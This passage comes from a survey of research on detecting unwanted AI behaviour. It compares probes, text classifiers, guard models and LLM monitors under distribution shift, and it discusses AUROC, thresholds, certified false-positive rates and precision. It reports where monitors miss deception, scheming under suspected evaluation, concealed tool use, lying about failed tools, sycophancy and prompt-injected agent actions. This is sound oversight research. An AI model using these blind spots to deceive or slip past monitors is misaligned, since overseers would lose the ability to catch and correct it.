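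On the user-opinion task, the model rarely reaches the suggested verdict by itself. If the user's opinion raises that verdict from 10% to 50% of rollouts, random flagging can reach a g-mean² of only 0.31. The higher chance level on the hint task may explain why Ivanova and colleagues found a higher g-mean² but a significantly lower AUROC there than on the user-opinion task.

Which detectors lost the most performance also depended on the task. On the hint task, the TF-IDF classifier had one of the two largest falls. On the user-opinion task, where the data shifted from moral anecdotes to sarcastic comments, it lost the least, while the probes and monitors fell to chance from in-distribution values as high as 0.81 and 0.83. Ivanova and colleagues infer from the higher AUROCs that much of this fall came from thresholds that didn't transfer. The PIQA test set has 1,196 rollouts but only 20 questions,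 and the sarcasm set has 4,633 rollouts from 98 comments, so a few unusual questions or comments could change the order of the methods, especially on PIQA.

### New benchmarks and programming languages

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probes on two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote about ten programs per problem, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each one was correct, without writing out any reasoning. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt had to predict whether the verdict was right.

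LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that call software libraries. For the language tests, Campos and colleagues used the same LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. If a problem appeared in the test, they kept it out of training in all three languages. The table gives the probe's AUROC, averaged over three ways of dividing the problems.

| Training data | Test data | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss |
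|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.829 |
| LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.507 |
| BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.516 | 0.476 |
| One language | Same language | 0.761 | 0.774 |
| One language | Another language | 0.668 | 0.668 |

Both probes trained on LiveCodeBench fell to an AUROC slightly below 0.5 on BigCodeBench. A Qwen3-Coder probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.639 there, so about 0.16 of the original probe's 0.22 drop came from a failure to transfer. A gpt-oss probe trained on BigCodeBench scored only 0.507, so retraining this kind of probe would recover little of the 0.35 drop.

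How often the model accepted its own programs probably explains the gpt-oss result. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of the programs passed the tests but the model accepted only 45%, so most of its mistakes were rejections of correct programs. Together with the accuracy figures that Campos and colleagues give for one of their three divisions of the data, these rates imply that the model was right in about 89% of its acceptances and only about 27% of its rejections. A detector that treated every acceptance as right and every rejection as wrong would have an AUROC of about 0.81. On BigCodeBench, the model was right in about 59% of its acceptances and 64% of its rejections, and the same detector would have an AUROC of about 0.47.

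The probe's actual AUROCs, 0.829 and 0.478, are very close to these values, so it may have learned little more than which answer the model was about to give. This confounder was strongly linked to the label on one benchmark and hardly at all on the other. Computing AUROC separately for yes and no verdicts would test this explanation. It doesn't fit the Qwen3-Coder probe, because the verdict alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.52 on LiveCodeBench, well below the probe's 0.699.

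The probes' AUROC fell by about 0.1 when the programming language changed. For Qwen3-Coder, Campos and colleagues reduced this loss by searching for a six-dimensional subspace of the activations that controlled the verdict, and restricting the probe to it. Copying the subspace's values from one input to another made the model give the first input's verdict. The restricted probe fell only from 0.758 to 0.728, and on average it beat the best method that didn't use this search by 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). Probes on random six-dimensional subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result. On gpt-oss, the restricted probe had no significant advantage. Even on Qwen3-Coder, its lead came mainly from recognising problems that the model judged unreliably, not from distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones on the same problem.

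Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program itself was correct, whatever the model's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.844 there but 0.656 on BigCodeBench. A probe trained on BigCodeBench did only slightly better on that benchmark, at 0.688. The probability that the model gave to "yes", which involves no training on labelled programs, also fell as a predictor, from 0.815 to 0.650. Most of the first probe's fall therefore reflects a shift in the mix of cases toward programs that are harder to judge.

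### New kinds of deception

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They placed each of 306 true statements after two system prompts, one describing the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each statement, so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely, and gave the probe only the activations for the remaining words, which were identical in both classes. They compared five probes, which differed in how they were fitted and how they combined activations across tokens, and did the same for sycophancy and for recognising high-stakes situations.

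| Property and test set | AUROC of the five probes | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, in-distribution | 0.948–1.000 | Too few negatives |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.818–0.992 | Too few negatives |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.554–0.706 | 1.1–7.8% |
| Deception, both new sets pooled | 0.571–0.722 | 1.8–7.5% |
| High stakes, in-distribution | 0.885–0.996 | 30.6–94.4% |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.686–0.774 | 2.3–7.3% |
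| Sycophancy, in-distribution | 0.928–0.976 | 60.2–86.5% |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802–0.879 | 1.8–20.0% |

The two new deception sets differ greatly, which the pooled range of 0.57 to 0.72 doesn't show. AI Liar has 54 examples and Roleplaying has 742, so the pooled result is close to the Roleplaying result. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical, and only the system prompt makes one of them a lie. For example, a sales assistant says that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and the prompt states whether this is true. In Roleplaying, the scenario stays the same and the answer changes. For example, a student with a late assignment either admits to procrastinating or invents a family emergency.

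AI Liar and Roleplaying both contain deception, but they differ in where the evidence for it lies, so the fall on Roleplaying best illustrates a change in how the property is expressed. A text classifier might instead do better on Roleplaying than on AI Liar. A TF-IDF classifier given only the answers would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on AI Liar, because the two classes contain the same texts, but on Roleplaying it could at least learn the wording of invented excuses.

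Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the same kind of honest and deceptive prompts (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). Bajwa and Poesio report that it scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, compared with 0.706 for their own best probe. They suggest that the larger model represents truth more clearly.

Scale may explain part of this difference, but the direct evidence cited for it is modest. In a study of high-stakes situations, the same type of probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model, 0.913 on a 27B model and 0.916 on a 70B model. That gain of 0.03 is much smaller than the 0.26 difference on Roleplaying. The two deception studies also chose the probe's layer by different methods, so researchers would have to run one procedure on both models to isolate the effect of size.

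The TPRs in the table fell even where the AUROC stayed fairly high. The attention probe for sycophancy went from an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.861 when the professor's false claims changed from geography, translation and similar subjects to arithmetic. At a 1% FPR, it caught 86.5% of sycophantic replies before the change and 5.0% after it. These TPRs are imprecise because the five highest-scoring of the 500 candid replies determine the threshold, but the fall is too large for that imprecision to explain.

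In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using labelled examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on four kinds of lie. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself. When the model denied knowing how to perform a hazardous task, although earlier tests had shown that it knew, five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19, which means they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies. This happened whether the probes used activations from a fifth or from two-thirds of the way through the model. At the default threshold, they caught at most 1% of these lies.

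The lies in this set are denials of knowledge. A probe that had learned to associate detailed, assertive answers with lying would therefore rank the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies, but Moustafa and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They trained a new probe on half of the set, and it scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half. Unlike the original probes, it used activations from after the model was asked whether its last response was deceptive. Its scores show that the two classes can be separated after such a question, but not that the original probes could have reached 0.95.

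On a third kind of lie, in which the model chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 at the shallower layer and 0.31 at the deeper one. The second value is below 0.5, which means the ranking was reversed. A developer who had picked the layer using another kind of lie would have had no warning that the direction of the ranking depended on depth.

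### Rewritten and translated traces

A reasoning trace is faithful if the steps it describes actually produced the answer. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors of faithfulness using a procedure called FaithShift. They took reasoning traces for 750 problems in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning, and altered them by paraphrasing, reordering steps, translating between English and Turkish, and making other changes, which gave 14,996 traces. Most of these changes should leave a faithful trace faithful, so a good detector should classify it the same way before and after. Their own detector, also called SIFT, tracks how the model's activations change over the trace.

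| Detector | Main evidence used | In-distribution | New domain | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing-features | Mentions of a planted cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Counterfactual | Effects of editing the trace | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hidden-state | Activations in the final layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Instance-level | Behaviour and internal features | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
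| Attribution-consistency | Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | Changes in activations | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The biasing-features detector is the closest of the six to a text classifier, since it is a logistic regression on whether and how the trace mentions a cue planted in the prompt. Its AUROC fell by 0.16 to 0.23 on new data. The counterfactual detector had the highest AUROC in-distribution but the lowest on new domains. SIFT had the lowest AUROC in-distribution but the highest, or tied for the highest, on new models and languages. In-distribution AUROC was a poor basis for choosing among these detectors for most of the shifts.

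Mohammad and colleagues report a gap for each of six detectors. For five of them, the gap equals the in-distribution AUROC minus the lowest of the three transfer AUROCs. They report a gap of 0.16 for attribution-consistency, but the same calculation gives 0.29, the largest of the six.

The study concluded that over 80% of the instability in detectors' verdicts comes from chance and not from distribution shift. Chance here means randomness in training the detector, not in sampling traces from the model. The researchers trained each detector four times, with different random starting points and orders of the training data. They counted how often the four versions disagreed about a trace, and subtracted this from how often the verdict changed when the trace was rewritten.

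The 80% figure holds for only one of the six detectors. For attribution-consistency, 28.2% of verdicts changed, and retraining alone accounted for 23.2 percentage points, or 82% of the changes. For the other five, retraining accounted for only 27% to 30% of the changes. For the biasing-features detector, for example, 31.0% of verdicts changed and retraining accounted for 9.3 points. The results for most of the detectors therefore point to distribution shift as the main cause.

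Unstable training doesn't explain the falls in AUROC either. Across the four trained versions of each detector, the standard deviation of the in-distribution score was between 0.006 and 0.025, while each detector's largest transfer loss was between 0.10 and 0.29. The verdict on a trace close to the threshold can still change between versions, even if the overall ranking barely moves. Averaging the four versions, as Mohammad and colleagues recommend, should make such verdicts more stable, but it won't remove a cue that all four learned from the same training data.

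In a separate test, Mohammad and colleagues trained SIFT on traces from one model and applied it to traces from seven others. The average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.76 on the model used for training. When they trained it on traces from four models, the average on models not used for training rose to 0.65. The language test covered only one pair of languages. Many traces are also versions of the same problem, so the effective sample size is closer to 750 than to 14,996.

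### Failures missing from the training data

All the tests so far depend on the assumption that the new data differ from the training data. This is hard to check for commercial safety classifiers, because their developers don't publish the large datasets they train them on. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on a set of 85,164 conversations from which they had excluded certain kinds of misbehaviour. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the classifiers on seven of the excluded kinds.

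The classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to read a conversation and output the probability that it is unsafe. Like a TF-IDF classifier, they classify text, but they are much larger and can use word order and meaning. Feng and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then measured the TPR on each kind of unsafe conversation. The table gives the results for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B.

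| Unsafe conversations | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, but this includes the kinds of failure that were in the training data. The average for the seven new kinds alone is 31.3%. The model flagged insecure code and lies about tools less often than ordinary safe conversations, so on these sets it did worse than flagging 1% of conversations at random.

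The scheming set is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a test on reasoning traces. It has 1,006 conversations in which a model writes in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation and changes its behaviour to pursue a harmful long-term aim. The guard model caught 37.1% of them without any training on scheming. This doesn't show how well it recognises awareness of evaluation on its own, because every conversation also involves a harmful plan.

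To check that the test sets were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training and test data for the property that defined each test set, such as lying about a failed tool call. It usually found the property in fewer than 1% of the training conversations, and most of these were the language model's mistakes. They also found that simple measures such as length couldn't identify the test sets. The audit covers only the classifiers' own training data. The pre-training data of the underlying language models probably included sycophancy and insecure code, though without these labels.

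Some new datasets also differ more from the training data than others, and such an audit can't measure by how much. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a related guard model, ordinary safe and unsafe conversations lay mostly along a single line. Conversations in the sycophancy and controlling sets fell along the same line, while those involving tools and insecure code lay far from it. The guard model had its two highest TPRs on the sets that looked most like its training data.

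Training on more kinds of misbehaviour improved detection of only some unfamiliar kinds. For each of the seven new kinds, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the other six and tested it on the one left out. They compared its detections with the combined detections of six models, each trained on just one of those six kinds. The model trained on all six did much better on concealed tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the others.

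Another remedy is to flag conversations that look unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues added measures of how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations and how surprising its words are. With both, the average TPR for the seven new kinds rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The extra detectors also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone had flagged none of them. The threshold depends only on familiar safe conversations, so the 1% FPR doesn't apply to unfamiliar ones. With the activation measure alone, adding 20 Swahili examples to the data that define what is familiar reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%.

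### Comparing text classifiers, probes and LLM monitors

In the testbed, probes or TF-IDF classifiers beat the LLM monitors on six of nine tasks. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, the earlier five-task version, concluded that standard LLM monitors struggle to generalise. Because the monitors had few or no labelled examples, Ivanova and colleagues don't claim that probes or TF-IDF classifiers are better in general. The comparison shows what a developer can gain by collecting labels for a particular property.

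The monitors have an advantage on tasks where general knowledge of reasoning models helps. GPT-5.2 can estimate how much reasoning a problem should need, which helps it decide whether a trace is unusually long for its prompt. Monitors did better on this task than the TF-IDF classifier and most of the probes.

Probes performed well compared with LLM monitors in a setting closer to real use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from the user's prompt, not from the model's reasoning. The training data contained no very long prompts, because training on them cost more than ten times as much as training on shorter ones. Earlier types of probe did poorly on long prompts, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from a short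 harmful passage. Probes that used the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text did better.

Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes were trained on labelled examples, while the language models were prompted to classify the requests. The study measured error as a weighted combination of false positives and false negatives at a fixed threshold, so the result doesn't establish which method ranks requests better. When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of requests the probe was least certain about and the probe for the rest, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the margins of error are wide.

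MOOD gives a more even comparison because it includes a guard model and a prompted monitor built from the same pre-trained model, Gemma 2 9B. The guard model was trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations. The monitor was trained to follow instructions in general, and was prompted to rate each conversation against a set of principles. If the guard model transferred poorly because it had learned the peculiarities of its labelled data, the monitor's detection rate should have fallen less on new kinds of failure. It fell slightly more in relative terms, from 50.1% to an average of 13.6%, compared with a fall from 90.8% to 31.3% for the guard model. The monitor did better on only three of the seven new kinds, and the guard model caught less than 3% of each of those. The monitor's clearest lead was on concealed tool use, where it caught 14.7% and the guard model caught 2.8%.

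## Why a good AUROC can hide a detector that fails in use

Someone has to deal with each alarm a detector raises. The alarms are worth that effort only if the detector ranks true cases above all but a few negatives, the threshold chosen earlier still suits the new traces, and the property is common enough that false alarms don't far outnumber true ones. AUROC measures only the ranking, and it averages over all of it, including the parts below any threshold that would be used in practice.

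### Detection at a low false positive rate

Most traces lack the property, so a developer who monitors many of them can usually tolerate an FPR of only about 1%. The part of the ROC curve up to that rate covers a hundredth of the horizontal axis and contributes at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that catches only 4% of true cases at 1% FPR can still have an AUROC of 0.99 if it catches all the others once the threshold drops slightly further.

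If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC determines the whole ROC curve. The gap between the class means, in standard deviations, is √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean flags 1% of the negatives, so the TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(gap − 2.33).

| AUROC | Gap between means | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | Highest possible g-mean² |
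|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 13% | 32% | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 57% | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 75% | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 95% | 0.90 |

If the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the true cases at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). If the standard deviations differ, the same AUROC can go with a very different true positive rate (TPR). At 1% FPR, the TPR is 75% if the positives' standard deviation is twice the negatives', and 16% if it is half.

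Real detectors deviate from the table more than that. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell machine-written text from human writing. They trained it on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. Like a detector of reasoning, the resulting classifiers read only text. The last column below gives the TPR expected at the same AUROC if both classes' scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

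| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE (mixed topics) | FAID (academic writing) | 0.920 | 4.2% | 37% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | FAID | 0.785 | 34.0% | 11% |
| MAGE (mixed topics) | FAID | 0.718 | 3.8% | 7% |
| FAID | IntelLabs | 0.949 | 83.2% | 49% |
| MAGE | IntelLabs | 0.931 | 52.9% | 41% |

Two of the transfers have similar AUROCs, 0.920 and 0.949, but at 1% FPR one detector catches 4% of machine-written texts and the other catches 83%. The three results on FAID show the problem more directly because they use the same test texts. There, the detector trained on MIRAGE has a higher AUROC than the one trained on IntelLabs, but catches an eighth as many machine-written texts at 1% FPR.

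LLM monitors can also miss many true cases when the threshold allows few false positives. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut the TPR at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. The model's confidence in its wrong verdicts grew as it reasoned. In one case, the probability it gave that a harmless request for a script about making money with AI tools was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. When some safe texts score as high as the most dangerous ones, a threshold strict enough to exclude those safe texts also excludes the dangerous ones. Combining the scores from the two modes recovered much of the advantage of each.

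Those scores came from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". When Chegini and colleagues had the models state their confidence instead, the TPR at 1% FPR was zero on several datasets. Tied scores can produce this result. Suppose a monitor gives 80% of positives and 3% of negatives a confidence of 100, and gives the rest 0. Its AUROC is 0.885, but no threshold with an FPR of 1% or less flags anything. The confidence monitors in the testbed of Ivanova and colleagues also report a number from 0 to 100, so their AUROCs are a poor guide to their TPR at a low FPR.

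### When an old threshold no longer fits

Researchers usually calculate TPR at 1% FPR by using the test labels to choose the threshold. A developer has to choose the threshold beforehand, using other data, and then keep it.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold that 1% of negatives exceed, and a change in the traces then raises every score by one standard deviation. AUROC stays the same because the scores keep the same order. But the threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean instead of 2.33, so the FPR rises from 1% to 9%.

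If the AUROC is 0.95 and every score rises by one standard deviation, the FPR rises, but so does the TPR, from 50% to 84%. A developer who counted only the cases caught would think the detector had improved. If every score falls by one standard deviation instead, the TPR drops to 16% and the FPR to 0.04%. That failure is harder to notice because the detector flags fewer cases.

The same kind of shift lowers g-mean². With normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95, the best threshold gives a g-mean² of 0.77. If all scores then rise by two standard deviations, the same threshold gives 0.20.

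Shen and colleagues found a large shift of this kind when they trained a detector on nine of MAGE's ten topics and tested it on the tenth. The AUROC averaged 0.934 over the ten topics, but 60.4% of the human-written texts received a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. The AUROC was still high because most machine-written texts scored even closer to 1. With the threshold set at 1% FPR for each new topic, the detector caught an average of 58.8% of machine-written texts, but a developer would need labelled texts from that topic to find the threshold. Using ten labelled examples per class from each topic and a combination of two detectors raised the detection rate to 69.0%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.934 to 0.947.

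In the testbed, poorly tuned thresholds probably explain some of the low g-mean² scores. On the self-deletion task, the linear and SAE probes had the highest g-mean², while the attention probe, the TF-IDF classifier and the LLM monitors were only moderately above chance. But AUROC was similar across the probes and the confidence monitors, and Ivanova and colleagues conclude that poor threshold tuning, rather than a lack of signal, caused their differences in g-mean². That comparison doesn't include the TF-IDF classifier, so its lower g-mean² may reflect a weaker ranking.

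This explanation is plausible because the validation sets for self-deletion are small. One has 32 cases from eight puzzles, and the other has 52 cases from 16 chemistry questions. If a threshold has a true TPR and TNR of 0.8, its g-mean² measured on 16 cases of each class has a standard error of about 0.11. The best of 99 thresholds on such a set could easily be mediocre on the test set.

Ivanova and colleagues also blame the thresholds for much of the fall in g-mean² on sarcastic comments in the user-opinion task. A small validation set is a less likely cause here, since the set has 1,408 rollouts from 42 anecdotes. A misplaced threshold could cause a large loss. The entropy-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data, and if its scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a well-placed threshold would give an ordinary g-mean² of about 0.56. But the researchers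 didn't re-tune the thresholds on that data, so they haven't shown how much of the loss a new threshold would recover. Choosing thresholds on half of the sarcastic comments and measuring g-mean² on the other half would test this.

For a rare property, a developer can correct part of the problem without labels by setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of new traces. If one trace in a thousand has the property, a threshold that flags the highest-scoring 1% has an FPR of at most 1.001%, because nearly all the traces are negatives. This limits the number of alarms after a shift, but the TPR remains unknown. This method works badly for a common property. If 30% of traces have it, the top 1% may all be true cases, and the threshold will be far stricter than necessary.

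### Certifying a false positive rate

A developer may want more than an estimate of the FPR, such as 95% confidence that it is at most 5%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a standard calculation to find how many negatives this requires. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent negatives and flags only traces that score above it. The true FPR can exceed 5% only if all m scores fall below the point that 5% of negatives exceed, which happens with probability 0.95^m. The developer needs at least 59 negatives for this probability to drop below 5%.

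In general, to be confident at level 1 − δ that the FPR is at most α, the developer needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Certifying a limit on the false-positive rate at 95% confidence takes at least 29 negatives for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and meeting them doesn't guarantee how many true cases the detector will catch. The balanced validation sets for self-deletion have only about 16 and 26 negatives, too few to certify even a 10% limit, though Ivanova and colleagues didn't try to certify one.

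Certification also makes the detector stricter than its nominal limit requires. If the threshold is the highest of 59 negative scores, new negatives exceed it 1.7% of the time on average, rather than the allowed 5%. More negatives narrow this gap, because the developer can then use the second-highest score, or a lower one, and still stay within the limit. In one of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. An uncertified threshold aimed at a 10% FPR caught 81.3% of refusals but produced false alarms on 11.4% of the other requests. The certified threshold, based on 372 negatives, caught 77.8% of refusals, with false alarms on 8.7% of the other requests.

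Gao's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, went much worse. An attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output, and the monitor must predict whether the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, will carry it out. Each case was a set of up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao set the thresholds on 100 negative cases and tested them on cases with different user tasks.

A probe on the average activations over the agent's whole input had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% FPR setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once, and at the 10% setting it caught four. The AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over whole cases, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same task. The probe raised no false alarms at either setting, which suggests a lower threshold might have caught more cases within the permitted FPR.

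Three other monitors in the same test erred in the opposite direction: a probe on the last token, a monitor that used text and another language model's forecasts, and a combination of the two. Their AUROCs were about 0.80, but at the 10% setting they raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of the 75 cases that had at least one harmless attempt. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. The certificate relies on new negatives coming from the same distribution as the old ones, so it doesn't protect against distribution shift.

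Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and labels the AgentDojo test "support-insufficient" because it has only 38. Two more cases would hardly have improved the 5% result, since catching none of 38 makes a true detection rate above 8% unlikely. In another test, on an agent that operates business software in a web browser, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because only 23 independent negatives were available for setting one. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao rightly doesn't count that as a success.

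Gao's results include a case where adding a probe improved an alarm. A monitor that combined a probe with the text had an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes inputs. At the 5% setting, it caught 64.2% of them, while a monitor that used only the text caught 37.8%. At the 10% setting, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

### How many alarms are right

Even a detector with a high TPR, a low FPR and a threshold that still fits can produce mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is called precision, or positive predictive value. If π is the base rate,

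precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose one trace in a thousand has the property, and a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. Among 100,000 traces, 100 have the property, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 others, so only 80 of the 1,079 flagged traces, or about 7%, have the property. On a test set where half the traces have the property, about 99% of the traces flagged by the same detector would have it.

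Whether 7% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If alarms go to a reviewer, they would read 13 or 14 traces for each true case, which may be worthwhile if the alternative is to read 100,000. If each alarm blocked a user's request, the detector would block more than 12 harmless requests for every harmful one. To make half the alarms right at the same TPR, the developer would have to cut the FPR to 0.08%. Certifying an FPR that low would take about 3,700 independent negatives.

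*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, gives an example with a weaker ranking. A tool with an AUROC of 0.70 might have a precision of about 70% when half of the people go on to offend, about 25% when 10% do, and about 10% when 3% do. If the TPR and FPR were the same in all three cases, the last two figures would be 21% and 7%, so the paper's approximations imply a somewhat stricter threshold for rarer outcomes. With either set of figures, precision falls sharply while AUROC stays at 0.70.

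The base rate also affects which threshold a developer should choose. The thresholds in the testbed maximise g-mean², which gives equal weight to the TPR and the TNR. For normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.95, this threshold has a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 12%. That is reasonable when half the traces are positive, but when only one in a thousand is positive, fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to the Youden index (TPR + TNR − 1). They argue that the threshold should be based on the consequences of each kind of error, and that false positives and false negatives almost never matter equally in medicine.

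### When AUROC is still the right measure

None of this makes AUROC misleading if people use it for what it measures. Van Calster and colleagues reject that criticism because AUROC describes how well a model separates two classes and was never meant to describe the consequences of errors. They add that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

The best argument for AUROC is that a threshold is much easier to replace than a ranking. Given a few hundred labelled negatives from the new data, a developer can correct a misplaced threshold in an afternoon. A detector that ranks badly needs new training, new features or a different method. Researchers comparing methods before anyone has decided how to use them would therefore learn little from penalising a method for its threshold. On the self-deletion task, where the thresholds depend on 32 or 52 cases, AUROC is probably the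 fairer measure.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, recommend AUROC for this kind of comparison because, without a known use, there is no reason to prioritize fixing one ranking error over another. They treat deployment separately, since there people can estimate how much each kind of error matters and choose a measure accordingly.

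A new threshold can't repair every detector. The classifier trained on MIRAGE caught 4.2% of FAID's machine-written texts at 1% FPR, and no other threshold would let it catch more at that FPR. AUROC alone is also not enough to choose between two detectors when their ROC curves cross. On FAID, the classifier trained on IntelLabs does better at 1% FPR and the one trained on MIRAGE does better on average, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms the developer can accept. Setting a new threshold requires data, too. If a developer will keep the old threshold, the relevant results are the detector's TPR and FPR at that threshold on new data.

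### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC measures the area under the curve only over the FPRs where the detector might operate, for example 0 to 5%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average TPR within it. In the small example with three positives and four negatives, the TPR is 1/3 up to an FPR of 25%, so the average TPR over that range is 0.33, although the full AUROC is 0.83. A random detector would average 0.125 over the same range.

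In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to maximise partial AUROC at FPRs up to 10%. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified 10% setting the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who selected by full AUROC would have kept the probe that did worse at this setting. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% setting failed, lowering the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

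Van Calster and colleagues object that partial AUROC needs a cut-off that nobody can justify in general, because the tolerable FPR depends on the base rate and the TPR. They also object that it is harder to interpret. A model for diagnosing ovarian cancer had an AUROC of 0.91 but a partial AUROC of 0.14 when they ignored TPRs below 0.8, and a reader has to know that the highest possible value was 0.2. Their first objection applies less to a detector whose alarms go to a fixed number of reviewers, since the reviewers' capacity sets the cut-off. But then the TPR at that cut-off answers the developer's question more directly. Partial AUROC is mainly useful as a steadier measure when the exact cut-off is undecided.

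### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR, also called recall, at every threshold. Researchers often approximate the area under this curve, the AUPRC, by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive's score. In the small example, precision is 1 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so average precision is 0.81. If we replace each negative with a hundred copies, the precision values become 1, 2/102 and 3/103, and average precision falls to 0.35, while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

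Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare because of this sensitivity to the base rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* makes the classic case for them, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the advice, arguing that a low FPR can hide many false positives.

McDermott and colleagues dispute the further claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models when positives are rare. They prove that the two measures weight errors differently. AUROC is 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at the score of each positive in turn. To get AUPRC, divide each FPR by the share of all traces that score above that threshold, multiply the average by the share of negatives, and subtract the result from 1. Few traces score above a high threshold, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more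 in AUPRC.

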